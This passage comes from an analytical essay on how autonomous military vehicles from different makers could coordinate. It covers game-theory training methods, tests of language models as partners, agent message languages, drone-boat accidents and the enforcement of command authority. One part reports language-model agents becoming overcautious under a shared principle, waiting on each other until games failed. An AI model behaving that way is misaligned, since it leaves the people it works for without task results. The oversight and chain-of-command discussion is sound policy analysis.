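Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Other-Play. It lists the ways of relabelling a game that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping colours in Hanabi, and relabels the partner's game at random during training:

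```
ordinary joint training:   maximise  J(π1, π2)
Other-Play:                maximise  average over φ of  J(π1, φ(π2))
```

J is the team's expected score, π1 and π2 are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling. A private code such as "blue means play the first card" no longer raises the score, because the partner may see blue as red.

They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with each other. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) later ran a similar test with three players. Its method trains an agent to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. The average scores were:

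| Hanabi team | Trained together | Trained apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, ordinary joint training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Two players, with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Two players, with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Three players, Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Three players, Off-Belief Learning | 20.52 | 20.41 |

The drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is the clearest evidence against relying on learned signals. In one mixed pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removes much of the problem, but some private codes still work after relabelling. For example, one agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card".

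With Off-Belief Learning, agents score almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with partners they trained with, but the method lowers scores between partners that trained together by about three and a half points. A force that expects its systems to work with unfamiliar partners might accept that reduction.

Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a conventionally trained one. They still lost all their lives in 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent.

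The agents in these mixed teams were more alike than rival products would be, because each experiment used one research group's software. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in programming matter. They made 22 versions of Other-Play for another cooperative game, Yokai, and discarded 11 whose agents played poorly even with the partners they had trained with. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with agents from separate training runs of the same version, and 4.85 with agents from other versions.

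That is encouraging for anyone who buys from several makers, but every version used Other-Play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes this problem, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, from ad hoc teamwork, where partners may use different training methods. Rival makers who want the benefit of Other-Play would have to agree to train with it, which may well be easier than agreeing on a language.

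### Language models as partners

Language models might make even that agreement unnecessary, since they have all learned from much the same human writing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with small games. In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. Bob earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a lamp for free, or leave it off. She can also pay 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

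The lamp is useful only if both players have the same code for it. Suppose they do with probability p, and otherwise have opposite codes. Using the lamp then has an expected payoff of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which exceeds the payoff of 5 from removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. Strangers have no good reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

Five models wrote programs to play both roles, and the researchers then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. The instructions explained that the score would depend on play with unfamiliar partners. The averages were:

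| Instructions | Both roles from one program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| With a shared written principle | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

The programs often used alphabetical order to choose a code, but applied it differently. That rule would also give different answers across a coalition's languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. When the models played move by move instead of writing programs, Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit lamp as the natural signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog".

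The shared principle was a short text telling the models to avoid any code or division of roles that they could just as well reverse. It nearly eliminated the disasters. In a later test where four models played move by move, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5.

But the principle can make agents too cautious. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that can't hold both for long. With the principle, the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast paired with itself rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. In a ten-round game similar to the lamp game, where partners have time to develop a code, the same model's score fell from about 96 to 50.

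Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6% to 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 removed it 74% of the time when it had more time to reason, up from 0%.

Mixed teams do better when partners can work out an action's meaning from the situation. Hayler and colleagues also used a game in which one player shows a card to point to a target card in the partner's hand. In mixed pairs drawn from four models, the partner found the target every time in three kinds of situation and 92% of the time in the hardest kind. Programs written by several models also solved a game in which Alice can jump to show Bob that a trampoline is ready, not a tiger. Bob can infer this because Alice would have no reason to risk jumping otherwise.

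Davidson and colleagues showed each of two agents half of a maze and had them agree on every move by talking freely, with no prescribed notation. Almost all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone, even when paired with a copy of themselves. In one failure, an agent gave coordinates as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither exposed the mistake.

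The opening message strongly affected the result. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, where 1 means that they reached the goal. o3 typically began by defining the coordinates, which created a small agreed language at the start of the task. This works well as long as the channel is open.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Hanabi teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini. With copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 and o4-mini averages 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between those levels. Hayler and colleagues caution that the strongest agents in that work relied on additional software for deductions, and that its scoring didn't give zero to teams that lost all their lives.

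### From games to military swarms

These games leave out much of a real mission. All the players want the same score and know how to earn it, and nobody is trying to deceive them, whereas the two commanders in the river mission want different things from the same aircraft. The games may also make cooperation look harder than it is, because real terrain offers more clues than ten nearly identical levers. For example, an aircraft already close to the northern road is the obvious one to watch it.

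The basic problem still arises wherever two choices are equally good. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but two identical cautious cars can block each other. The researchers consider success in their games necessary but not sufficient for real coordination.

Military swarms have worked without a leader. Centrum.cz's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti* reports that three American fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California in October 2016, and that the group adapted as drones joined and left. Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* describes a trial near Delhi that closely resembles the lost-aircraft problem. When a low battery forced one drone to return to base,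 the others divided its search area among themselves.

Both swarms did this by exchanging messages. The Indian drones continuously shared their state, intentions and tasks over a network. The company behind that network says its system keeps working when an enemy jams the link to the controller, but the article doesn't describe a test with the links between the drones jammed.

CHIP's *Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał* (2026) reports a flight test closer to electronic warfare. L3Harris drones detected unknown radio emissions and passed the data to a shared network, and Shield AI's software then routed later drones around the danger. This could help a swarm avoid a jammer, as long as the network keeps working.

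These trials are good evidence for control without a central station, but they don't test cooperation when units can't communicate. The camera-guided flocks come closer to doing so, since they have no radio link. However, staying together is a much simpler task than dividing two roads between units.

### The lost aircraft with no messages

Suppose that all the radios at the river are jammed and the southern aircraft can see its northern neighbour only at a distance. The neighbour drops behind a ridge and doesn't reappear for ten minutes. With invented probabilities, the survivor could reason as follows:

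| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of this behaviour | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has crashed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| It is avoiding fire | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| It is taking a closer look at the road | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Each final figure is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all three products. The survivor can therefore infer, without receiving any message, that the northern road is probably unwatched.

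The aircraft must then decide whether to stay on the southern road or patrol both roads by the long way round. Suppose that staying is worth 10 if the neighbour returns and 5 if it has crashed, while patrolling both is worth 7 in either case. Patrolling both is better if the probability of a crash is above 60%, as it is here, so the aircraft sets off. If another maker had started with a 5% chance of a crash and a 35% chance of avoiding fire, its aircraft would put the probability of a crash at 49% and stay. The values 10, 5 and 7 also represent the commander's priorities, which the aircraft can't learn by watching its neighbour.

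The rule for spreading out gives a worse result. With no neighbour left, the survivor's share is the whole area, so the rule sends it to the middle, roughly where the village is. Only the imaginary neighbours around the closed zone would keep the survivor out.

The robot can help by moving. If it leaves a good hiding place and drives to where it can see the southern road, the most likely reason is to free the aircraft to go north. This resembles Alice's jump, though the aircraft might conclude that the robot is only looking for better cover.

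Other facts leave no trace in anyone's behaviour. Suppose the commander has cancelled the order to watch the roads, but the jamming kept the cancellation from both machines. The robot behaves exactly as it would if the order still stood:

```
P(robot's actions | order cancelled)  =  P(robot's actions | order stands)
```

No amount of watching the robot can then change the survivor's estimate. If the robot had received the cancellation and driven home, its departure would be some evidence, but a damaged robot might also drive home.

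Permission is even harder to infer. If the survivor had seen its neighbour cross the village before the crash, it might infer that the commander had allowed the crossing. But the permission might have been for the neighbour alone, or the neighbour might have had a fault. Even if the survivor correctly guesses that the commander would say yes, it doesn't have permission unless he actually gives it. The survivor could also see that the second commander's convoy is under fire without learning whether he has any authority to redirect the aircraft.

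### Which tasks need a message

Vehicles can cooperate just by observing each other's behaviour when the fact they need to know visibly changes what a teammate does, and when a wrong guess is easy to correct. Flying in formation, avoiding collisions and spreading out over a search area all meet both conditions. If two drones briefly search the same field, they can see each other and separate. The remaining vehicles can also fill a gap if it is visible and they are able to cover it.

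Machines in a team need more than observation of each other when only one of them knows a fact. If a robot has seen a landslide close the northern road, an aircraft can't learn this by watching the robot stay where it is. They also need more when either of two machines could go first, though a rule set before the mission would be enough, such as letting the machine with the lower serial number go first.

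Orders and permissions come from someone with authority, so a machine has to receive them. Some, such as a closed zone or an expiry time, can be loaded before takeoff and still apply if communication is lost. But if the commander changes them after jamming starts, an aircraft can't learn of the change from what it observes.

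## Whether separate builders can keep to one meaning

Orders and permissions have to be sent as messages, which are only useful if the machines at both ends interpret them the same way. Every proposal for a common language assumes that rival builders can ensure this. An army would want to check that assumption before deploying the machines, but the most ambitious languages define meaning in a way that makes it very hard to check.

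### Testing for a belief

Suppose an army hires a laboratory to certify that the southern aircraft uses `tell` correctly. Under Labrou and Finin's definition, the aircraft may tell the robot that the northern road is clear only if it believes this. The laboratory can record the message, but it also has to find out whether the aircraft believed the road was clear.

One maker's program might store the statement in a database. Another's might keep a probability and send the message whenever the figure is above 0.7. A third maker might have wrapped old control software in a small program that sends "clear" whenever the old software raises no alarm. All three aircraft send identical text. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, use a wrapped legacy program as their example. They point out that nobody can prove anything about how it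 communicates, because there is no precise definition of when the old software believes something. An inspector could read every line of the source code and still not know which variable to count as a belief.

Labrou and Finin left this gap open. They expected each application's programmer to write the code that handles each performative, and they noted that an agent can process a message without conforming to its definition. Their account of disbelief also depends on the builder. An agent doesn't believe a statement if it can't prove the statement from what it knows, and what counts as a proof varies from system to system. If the robot asks whether the northern road is clear, an aircraft that has seen tanks there and an aircraft that hasn't looked yet can both correctly give the same negative answer.

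A defender of these languages could argue that the definitions predict behaviour, which a laboratory can test, but such a test can't distinguish a robot that breaks the rule from one with a poor camera. If the laboratory stages a crash in front of a robot and the robot doesn't report it, the maker can say that the software never formed the belief that there had been a crash.

### Meaning as a public commitment

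The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed a way round the problem in 1998. He complained that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still couldn't communicate, and he wanted to define messages by the commitments they create in public. In the notation that later became common, a commitment has four parts:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. In the river mission, the southern aircraft might make this commitment before anything goes wrong:

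```
C(aircraft, robot,
  robot reports that the northern aircraft is down,
  aircraft sends a picture of the northern road within 30 minutes)
```

An observer who has only the messages and a clock can follow it from start to finish:

| Time | Message | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The aircraft agrees to the robot's request | Created, but nothing is due yet |
| 23:10 | The robot reports that the northern aircraft is down | The condition is met, and the picture is due by 23:40 |
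| 23:34 | The aircraft sends the picture, with its position and the time | Discharged |

If 23:40 passes without a picture, the aircraft has broken its commitment, whatever it believed or intended. The robot, as creditor, can release the aircraft early. The rules might also let the aircraft hand the commitment to another vehicle, or cancel it by taking on a new one, such as explaining the cancellation to the commander.

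Similarly, a report sent as an *inform* can commit its sender to the truth of the content. If the northern aircraft turns out to be flying normally, the robot has broken a commitment, and nobody has to establish whether it lied or misread its camera.

The two approaches can give the same message different meanings. KQML has a performative called `advertise`, which an agent uses to announce that it will process a certain kind of request. Labrou and Finin say this commits the sender, but they define the commitment as an intention, which is private. In Singh's approach, the announcement itself creates the commitment, and a tester can check it by sending such a request and waiting for the result.

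Commitments also have weaknesses. Suppose a radio fault delays the robot's report until 23:18 and the picture arrives at 23:44. The picture is four minutes late by the robot's log but four minutes early by the aircraft's. The builders can start the clock when the aircraft acknowledges the report, but they have to agree beforehand on that and on how much of the road a picture must cover.

Unlike a joint goal, commitments also don't give the robot a reason to report the crash. Somebody has to add a commitment to do so, for instance that each machine will report any loss it sees. But what a machine sees is again a private state. A testable commitment needs a condition that outsiders can observe, such as an aircraft coming down within two kilometres of the robot and in its line of sight. Such conditions are slow to write and probably cover fewer accidents than the theory of joint goals does.

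### AgentSpeak as a test case

Another solution is to keep beliefs and intentions in the definitions and make them precise for one kind of program. Vieira and colleagues did this for AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents. An AgentSpeak agent has a list of beliefs, written as simple statements, and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event and a context that must hold before the agent can use it. A builder can then check whether the agent believes that the road is clear by inspecting the program's state.

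On this basis, Vieira and colleagues could specify exactly how an incoming message changes the receiver's beliefs and goals. Most earlier definitions had focused on the sender. The new rules also let developers prove properties of a group of communicating agents. As far as Vieira and colleagues knew, these were the first such semantics for a language of this kind in use in a real system, though researchers had worked on KQML since the early 1990s.

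Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is formally limited to AgentSpeak agents. If one maker writes the southern aircraft's software in AgentSpeak and another builds the robot on Soar, the army can check only the aircraft. It could require AgentSpeak from everyone, but suppliers using other languages would then have to rewrite software already in use. It would take less work for each maker to publish a mapping that identifies which states of its program count as believing a statement or holding a goal. Vieira and colleagues suggest that their ideas can carry over to other agent languages, but a maker of wrapped legacy software may have no sensible mapping to publish.

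Even between two AgentSpeak aircraft, the check does not cover how each one acts on a message, which depends on its plan library. Two aircraft could both correctly adopt the goal of watching the northern road and still watch it in different ways.

### Dialects and private messages

The history of agent languages is discouraging. KQML defined a set of message types, called performatives, but had no official implementation, so each group wrote its own and dialects multiplied. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents released its own standard in 2002. According to Vieira and colleagues, it was almost identical to KQML in concept and syntax but differed in its performatives and some details of meaning. The Foundation became part of the engineering body IEEE in 2005. Researchers have continued to use the Foundation's message format, but it never became standard in commercial software.

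Wood and colleagues at Soar Technology found the same problem within a single theory. They complained that the definitions underlying joint intention theory had slowly changed, and that researchers had not updated every message type to match. Some researchers had also redefined message types while the theory stayed the same. The result was a "hodge-podge" of sometimes incompatible definitions. Builders who followed the 1990 version, for example, lacked the later version's rule for telling teammates that an order had been cancelled.

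This is strong evidence against the most ambitious form of the 2004 claim. The definitions drifted within a small community whose members read and often co-wrote each other's papers and had no commercial reason to differ. Wood and colleagues responded by writing a single coherent set, adding utility messages that a working system needs but earlier papers had not defined. That was a reasonable repair for one project, but across an industry somebody would have to keep repeating it.

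Divergence is more controlled in drone standards. NATO's STANAG 4586 allows private messages for functions that the common messages don't cover. The U.S. Army publishes definitions of its private messages alongside its interoperability profiles, and one working group controls both. It keeps each of its two active sets of profiles in a computer model and generates the written specifications from that model, which should keep the documents within a set consistent.

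Private messages are much less dangerous when everyone can look up what they mean. But only eligible recipients can get the Army's documents, so an allied aircraft could comply with the NATO standard and still be unable to interpret an American aircraft's private messages. The newer set also expanded the handover process, so two American aircraft may each comply with their own profile but differ in how one station hands a vehicle to another.

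### The drone-boat tests of 2025

In 2025 the US Navy ran a series of tests off California with boats and control software from different companies. Several went wrong in public view, and they could be the first large-scale evidence of what happens when rival builders have to work together. The causes are less clear than the accidents:

- **Boats that stopped.** In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. They rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Four sailors warned of safety violations and of misguidance by the company, while the Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, relays the company's account of what seems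 to be the same event: a software fault, which it later fixed.
- **A capsized support boat.** On 23 June, an uncrewed boat under tow started its engine, accelerated past the support boat and overturned it. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed this to an "inadvertent command", on the basis of a preliminary investigation. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.
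- **A collision.** In July, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch another ran into its side and vaulted over it. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the two boats. The Pentagon has not given a cause.

*The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, cites one anonymous person with direct knowledge who said the June and July accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two other people said the Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind its product.

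Some of the year's disruptions came from the Starlink satellite network rather than from software by different makers. According to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, a Starlink outage in August left two dozen boats adrift for nearly an hour. In April, the network had struggled with the data load of several vehicles at once.

None of these reports shows that two makers gave one message different meanings. "Breakdowns in communication" could equally refer to lost messages, a wrong format or a crashed program. A shared formal language would not have kept Starlink running. It probably would not have prevented the June accident either, since the boat apparently received a command to start its engine and did so. A rule that a boat under tow ignores such commands might have helped, and a message standard with a table of states can include that rule.

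The tests are better evidence that a force may be unable to tell these causes apart afterwards, at least in public. If the boats and the external software had kept comparable logs of what each message required them to do, investigators could have checked whether a command arrived, whether the boat accepted it and what the boat did next.

Later trials went better, by the companies' own accounts. Seapower (2026) describes an exercise in which Ultra Maritime's sonar detected underwater vehicles. Anduril's software took in the tracks and passed the resulting picture to the Navy's control system, without a person relaying anything by hand. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a trial of about three and a half hours in which HD Hyundai's navigation software and Lattice ran together on one vessel. The companies said the trial included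 changes of mission, coordination between several vessels and responses to system failures.

A sonar track is an easy case for shared meaning because it reports a position that anyone can check against the real one. The Korean trial is closer to the harder problem, since both programs have to interpret a change of mission the same way. But the two companies had been partners for two years and could settle any doubt by talking to each other, while the 2004 claim is about builders who don't have that opportunity.

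### Civil agent protocols

Outside the armed forces, companies have recently agreed on common ways to connect AI agents much faster than the earlier agent languages spread. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a language model use outside tools such as a database or a calendar. OpenAI, a rival, adopted MCP in March 2025. Google followed in April with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other.

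MCP mostly fixes format. A tool's provider lists its name, a description in ordinary language, and the type of each input. If an aircraft were a tool, the entry might look like this in simplified form:

```
name:         watch_road
description:  Watch a road and report movement.
inputs:       road (text), minutes (number)
```

Software can reject an order that has a word where a number should be, but it can't determine whether 30 minutes is the length of the watch or the longest permitted gap between looks. The model has to infer that from the description, and two models may infer different meanings. A provider can also mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol treats these marks as hints that a program shouldn't rely on unless it trusts the provider.

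A2A goes a little further by defining a list of task states that every agent uses, such as working, completed, failed and waiting for more input. A client can therefore tell whether another agent has reported a task as finished. The protocol doesn't define what counts as finishing a particular task, so an agent assigned to watch a road could report the task completed after flying past once.

These protocols probably spread quickly because they require so little agreement. Their success supports the case for thin message standards, but it is weak evidence that builders could agree on duties and permissions as quickly.

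### The time it takes

Military languages have developed much more slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first proposal for a Battle Management Language and the coalition standard. At that pace, an army that started such a project when small drones first appeared over Ukraine's battlefields would not have finished it yet.

Ukraine's experience supports the case for speed. The officers whom the US Army secretary met already had an open-architecture system, while the US Army was still connecting closed ones. According to Chomsky, Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The company kept engineers beside Ukrainian units to watch the systems, send out updates and check whether the changes worked. Anduril has an obvious interest in this account, but its basic point is plausible. A drone that can't be changed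 for a year while a committee reviews its software may be useless by then.

Most wartime changes don't affect shared meanings. A new antenna or a better way to navigate under jamming doesn't change the definition of "watch". A force can let builders make such changes freely and require approval only for changes to the common terms. But a builder may change a meaning by accident. If an update turns the camera off between passes to save battery power, the aircraft no longer watches the road continuously, even though no one changed its messages.

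Ukraine's experience also offers little evidence about teams of autonomous machines. Its naval drones have had great success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but according to BNN Bloomberg they are primarily remote-controlled. When a person steers each boat, the operators can talk to each other and agree on what an order means. The US Navy wants swarms that act without human command, so it can't rely on operators to do this.

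### Smaller vocabularies, tests and purchase rules

Supporters of a common language can answer much of this criticism by proposing a smaller shared vocabulary. An army could start with the few words that vehicles need most, such as "watch", "hold" and "closed zone", and leave the rest to the builders.

To take invented numbers, suppose five makers each have a 99% chance of implementing any one term as the army intended, and that their mistakes are independent. With 20 terms, there are 100 chances for a mistake, and the probability that nobody makes one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With five terms, it rises to about 78%. If the army instead keeps all 20 terms and runs tests that catch nine mistakes in ten, the probability that no mistake gets past them is about 90%. On these figures, good tests help more than a shorter list. Real mistakes aren't independent, because several makers may misread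 the same vague definition, which is another reason to test early.

Trimming the shared vocabulary too far may also leave an army with more dialects, because builders will still need to express whatever it leaves out and will use private messages to do so.

Tests work best if they define a term by what observers can see. To test "watch", a laboratory could drive a vehicle along a simulated road at unannounced times and count how many of the trips the aircraft reports within five minutes. The laboratory wouldn't need to know the aircraft's internal state. It could also repeat the test after each software update, which would catch an update that makes the camera turn itself off.

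A common test suite also reduces the work, because ten makers need only ten trials instead of one for each of the 45 pairs. The Army already offers tools that check command messages and sensor data, but only to its own programmes and eligible vendors. Data links need a separate test because they involve firmware. Checking that an aircraft sends a valid message is much easier than checking that it watches a road properly, so a suite for tasks would have to include simulated missions. Builders may also tune their products to pass tests they have seen, so the Army should keep some of the simulated missions secret.

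Builders still need a reason to do all this, and the buyer can give them one. In September 2026 the US Navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels, ten from each of three companies, at an average of $40 million each. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reported that the candidates had first been tested at sea on whether they could understand their surroundings, manoeuvre without an operator and stay out for long periods. The announced criteria didn't include whether vessels from different companies could share a task. The Navy was spending about $1.2 billion, so it was in a good position to ask for that too.

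For the second phase of the same purchase, the acting head of the programme dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea to keep enough companies in the competition. A requirement for common meanings would face the same pressure, particularly if it excluded a firm with an otherwise excellent boat.

A buyer that rejected a vessel would also have to be able to defend the decision in court. Two companies that the Navy left out of the programme have sued, alleging that it excluded them unfairly. The buyer could defend a rejection with a log showing that the vessel accepted a task and missed the deadline, but it would find it much harder to convince a judge that the vessel had said something it didn't believe.

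## Where authority has to be enforced

Even if every maker defined "closed zone" the same way, something would still have to keep the aircraft out of the village. Designers can put the rules of authority in the aircraft so that it can work out who may lift the restriction and for how long. Or they can leave authority with human commanders and the network that carries their orders, and build the aircraft to follow any order received through the proper channel. Wood and colleagues wanted agents to work from explicit definitions of authority, which suggests the first design. The message standards now in service are closer to the second.

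### What law and policy require

In international criminal law, command responsibility means that a commander can be guilty of crimes his subordinates commit if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes human subordinates, since a machine can't commit a crime. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for the moral and legal responsibility of whoever deploys an autonomous system. Moral responsibility requires that the commander decided freely, knew enough to foresee the consequences and was capable of making the decision. Legal responsibility requires an adequate connection between a person and the machine. Devitt quotes the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who hold that this connection can exist even when the person and the machine are separated in space and time, as long as a specific person directs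 the device and answers for its behaviour.

States must review new weapons for legality, but according to Devitt, international law doesn't specifically prohibit autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules requiring that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon effectively and deactivate it in time. That standard would be hard to meet with a weapon that has lost its communications link. Neither existing law nor the Red Cross proposal determines where the rules of authority must be stored. A commander could be accountable for an aircraft whether it holds a formal definition of authority or obeys a single locked control station.

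American policy is similar. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement concerns what people can do and doesn't prescribe a machine-readable definition of authority. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also leaves out an unarmed aircraft that only watches a road, though it could still fly over a village without permission.

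On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, pointed to the more basic difficulty that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

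The memorandum also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement is closer to the 2004 claim than the directive is, because it applies to the system and not only to the people around it. But a control station that locks out unauthorised users could arguably meet it, even if the vehicle itself cannot reason about authority.

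Targeting doctrine may make this question more pressing. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revision approved in April foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine says that a person currently initiates the action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that forecast comes true, though, a commander would exercise authority mainly by intervening, which is impossible when the communication link is down.

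### Keeping authority outside the machine

Supporters of outside enforcement can point out that most of what they need already exists. Control stations have access codes, staffs have procedures for approving missions, and networks can check who sent an order before passing it on. If an officer without authority tries to redirect an aircraft, a gateway can reject the order before any vehicle receives it. The army can keep the rules in one list that officers and auditors can read. To change who may open a closed zone, it edits the list instead of asking ten manufacturers to revise their planning software.

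People can also apply controls long before a mission. Devitt describes Australia's system, which starts with legal limits on design and continues through testing, training, government approval to deploy, and targeting permissions for a particular operation. The armed forces must keep an auditable record of decisions. A court or inquiry could follow that record much more easily than it could interpret a planner's internal state.

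Outside controls can also cover authority that no order mentions, such as the power to install software updates. An update can change what an aircraft treats as a closed zone. Under NSPM-11, departments must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A contract can impose this rule, and the aircraft can enforce it by accepting only updates signed with an approved key. The rule is hard to reconcile with the wartime practice of letting a company's engineers change the software while working beside the troops who use it.

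But procedures only work if people follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported these results:

- Four officials said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI.
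- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the tenets encourage this.
- The group that helps teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people, and by February it had filled three of the posts.

The sample covers only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding instructions. Still, an army that relies on people to check every permission needs enough trained staff, and the Pentagon had left most of the posts empty.

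### What only the vehicle can check

A gateway can enforce the closed zone only while every order to the aircraft passes through it. When the link to headquarters drops, the aircraft can still receive other transmissions, including forged orders from an enemy. The second commander can also reach it through his own network, which has correctly identified him but doesn't hold the first commander's restrictions. If the first commander gave permission to cross the village for an hour, only the aircraft can detect when the hour is over and whether it is about to cross anyway.

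The simplest rule is to have every aircraft fly home when it loses its link. Engineers can test it thoroughly, and the aircraft never has to judge an order. For some missions it is probably the right choice. At the river, though, it would let an enemy with a jammer clear both roads of observers whenever he liked. The shortest way home might also cross the village, so even an aircraft following this rule would need to store the zone's boundary on board.

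In July 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew received conflicting instructions. An air traffic controller told that crew to descend, while the collision-avoidance system in its cockpit instructed it to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other crew also descended, following its own system's instruction. German investigators found that the published rules for using these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules later made it clear that pilots must follow the system rather than the controller.

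Each crew had obeyed a legitimate source. With seconds left, nobody outside the two cockpits could have resolved the conflict, so the crews needed to know beforehand which instruction took priority. This is good evidence that a ranking has to be available wherever conflicting orders arrive. It is much weaker evidence that a formal theory of authority is needed, because a single priority rule was enough to fix the problem.

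A handover can also go wrong when everyone agrees on who is in charge. In April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone. One console in the ground station had locked up, so the pilot switched control to a second console. He hadn't matched its levers to the first console's settings, and one was in the position that shut off the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed his failure to use the checklist. The right person had control throughout, so a definition of authority wouldn't have helped. An onboard check that blocked any handover that changed the fuel setting in flight might have prevented the crash.

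The uncrewed boat that capsized a Navy support boat in June 2025 had received a command that started its engine, and the public still doesn't know whether a person or a fault sent that command. A log of signed commands could at least have identified the station that sent it. None of these three accidents involved an autonomous machine misjudging who had authority over it, so they are only indirect evidence about teams of such machines.

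### A signed permission to cross the village

Digital signatures let an aircraft check an order without contacting anyone. The commander's station signs each order with a secret private key, and each aircraft checks the signature with the matching public key it carries. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

In this example, the northern aircraft goes down at 23:10 and the link still works for a few minutes. The commander decides to let the survivor use the short route over the village for an hour:

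```
permission:   4417
issuer:       commander
holder:       southern-aircraft
action:       enter village-zone (map version 12)
condition:    stay above 3,000 metres
valid:        23:15 to 00:15
signature:    (a long number)
```

The permission then works as follows:

1. Before takeoff, headquarters loads a signed list of the officers who may open each zone. The list gives the commander the power to lift this restriction, as distinct from the mere ability to transmit.
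2. The commander fills in the permission. His station computes a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text, and signs it with the private key.
3. The aircraft computes the digest again and checks it against the signature. If someone has changed 00:15 to 05:00, the check fails.
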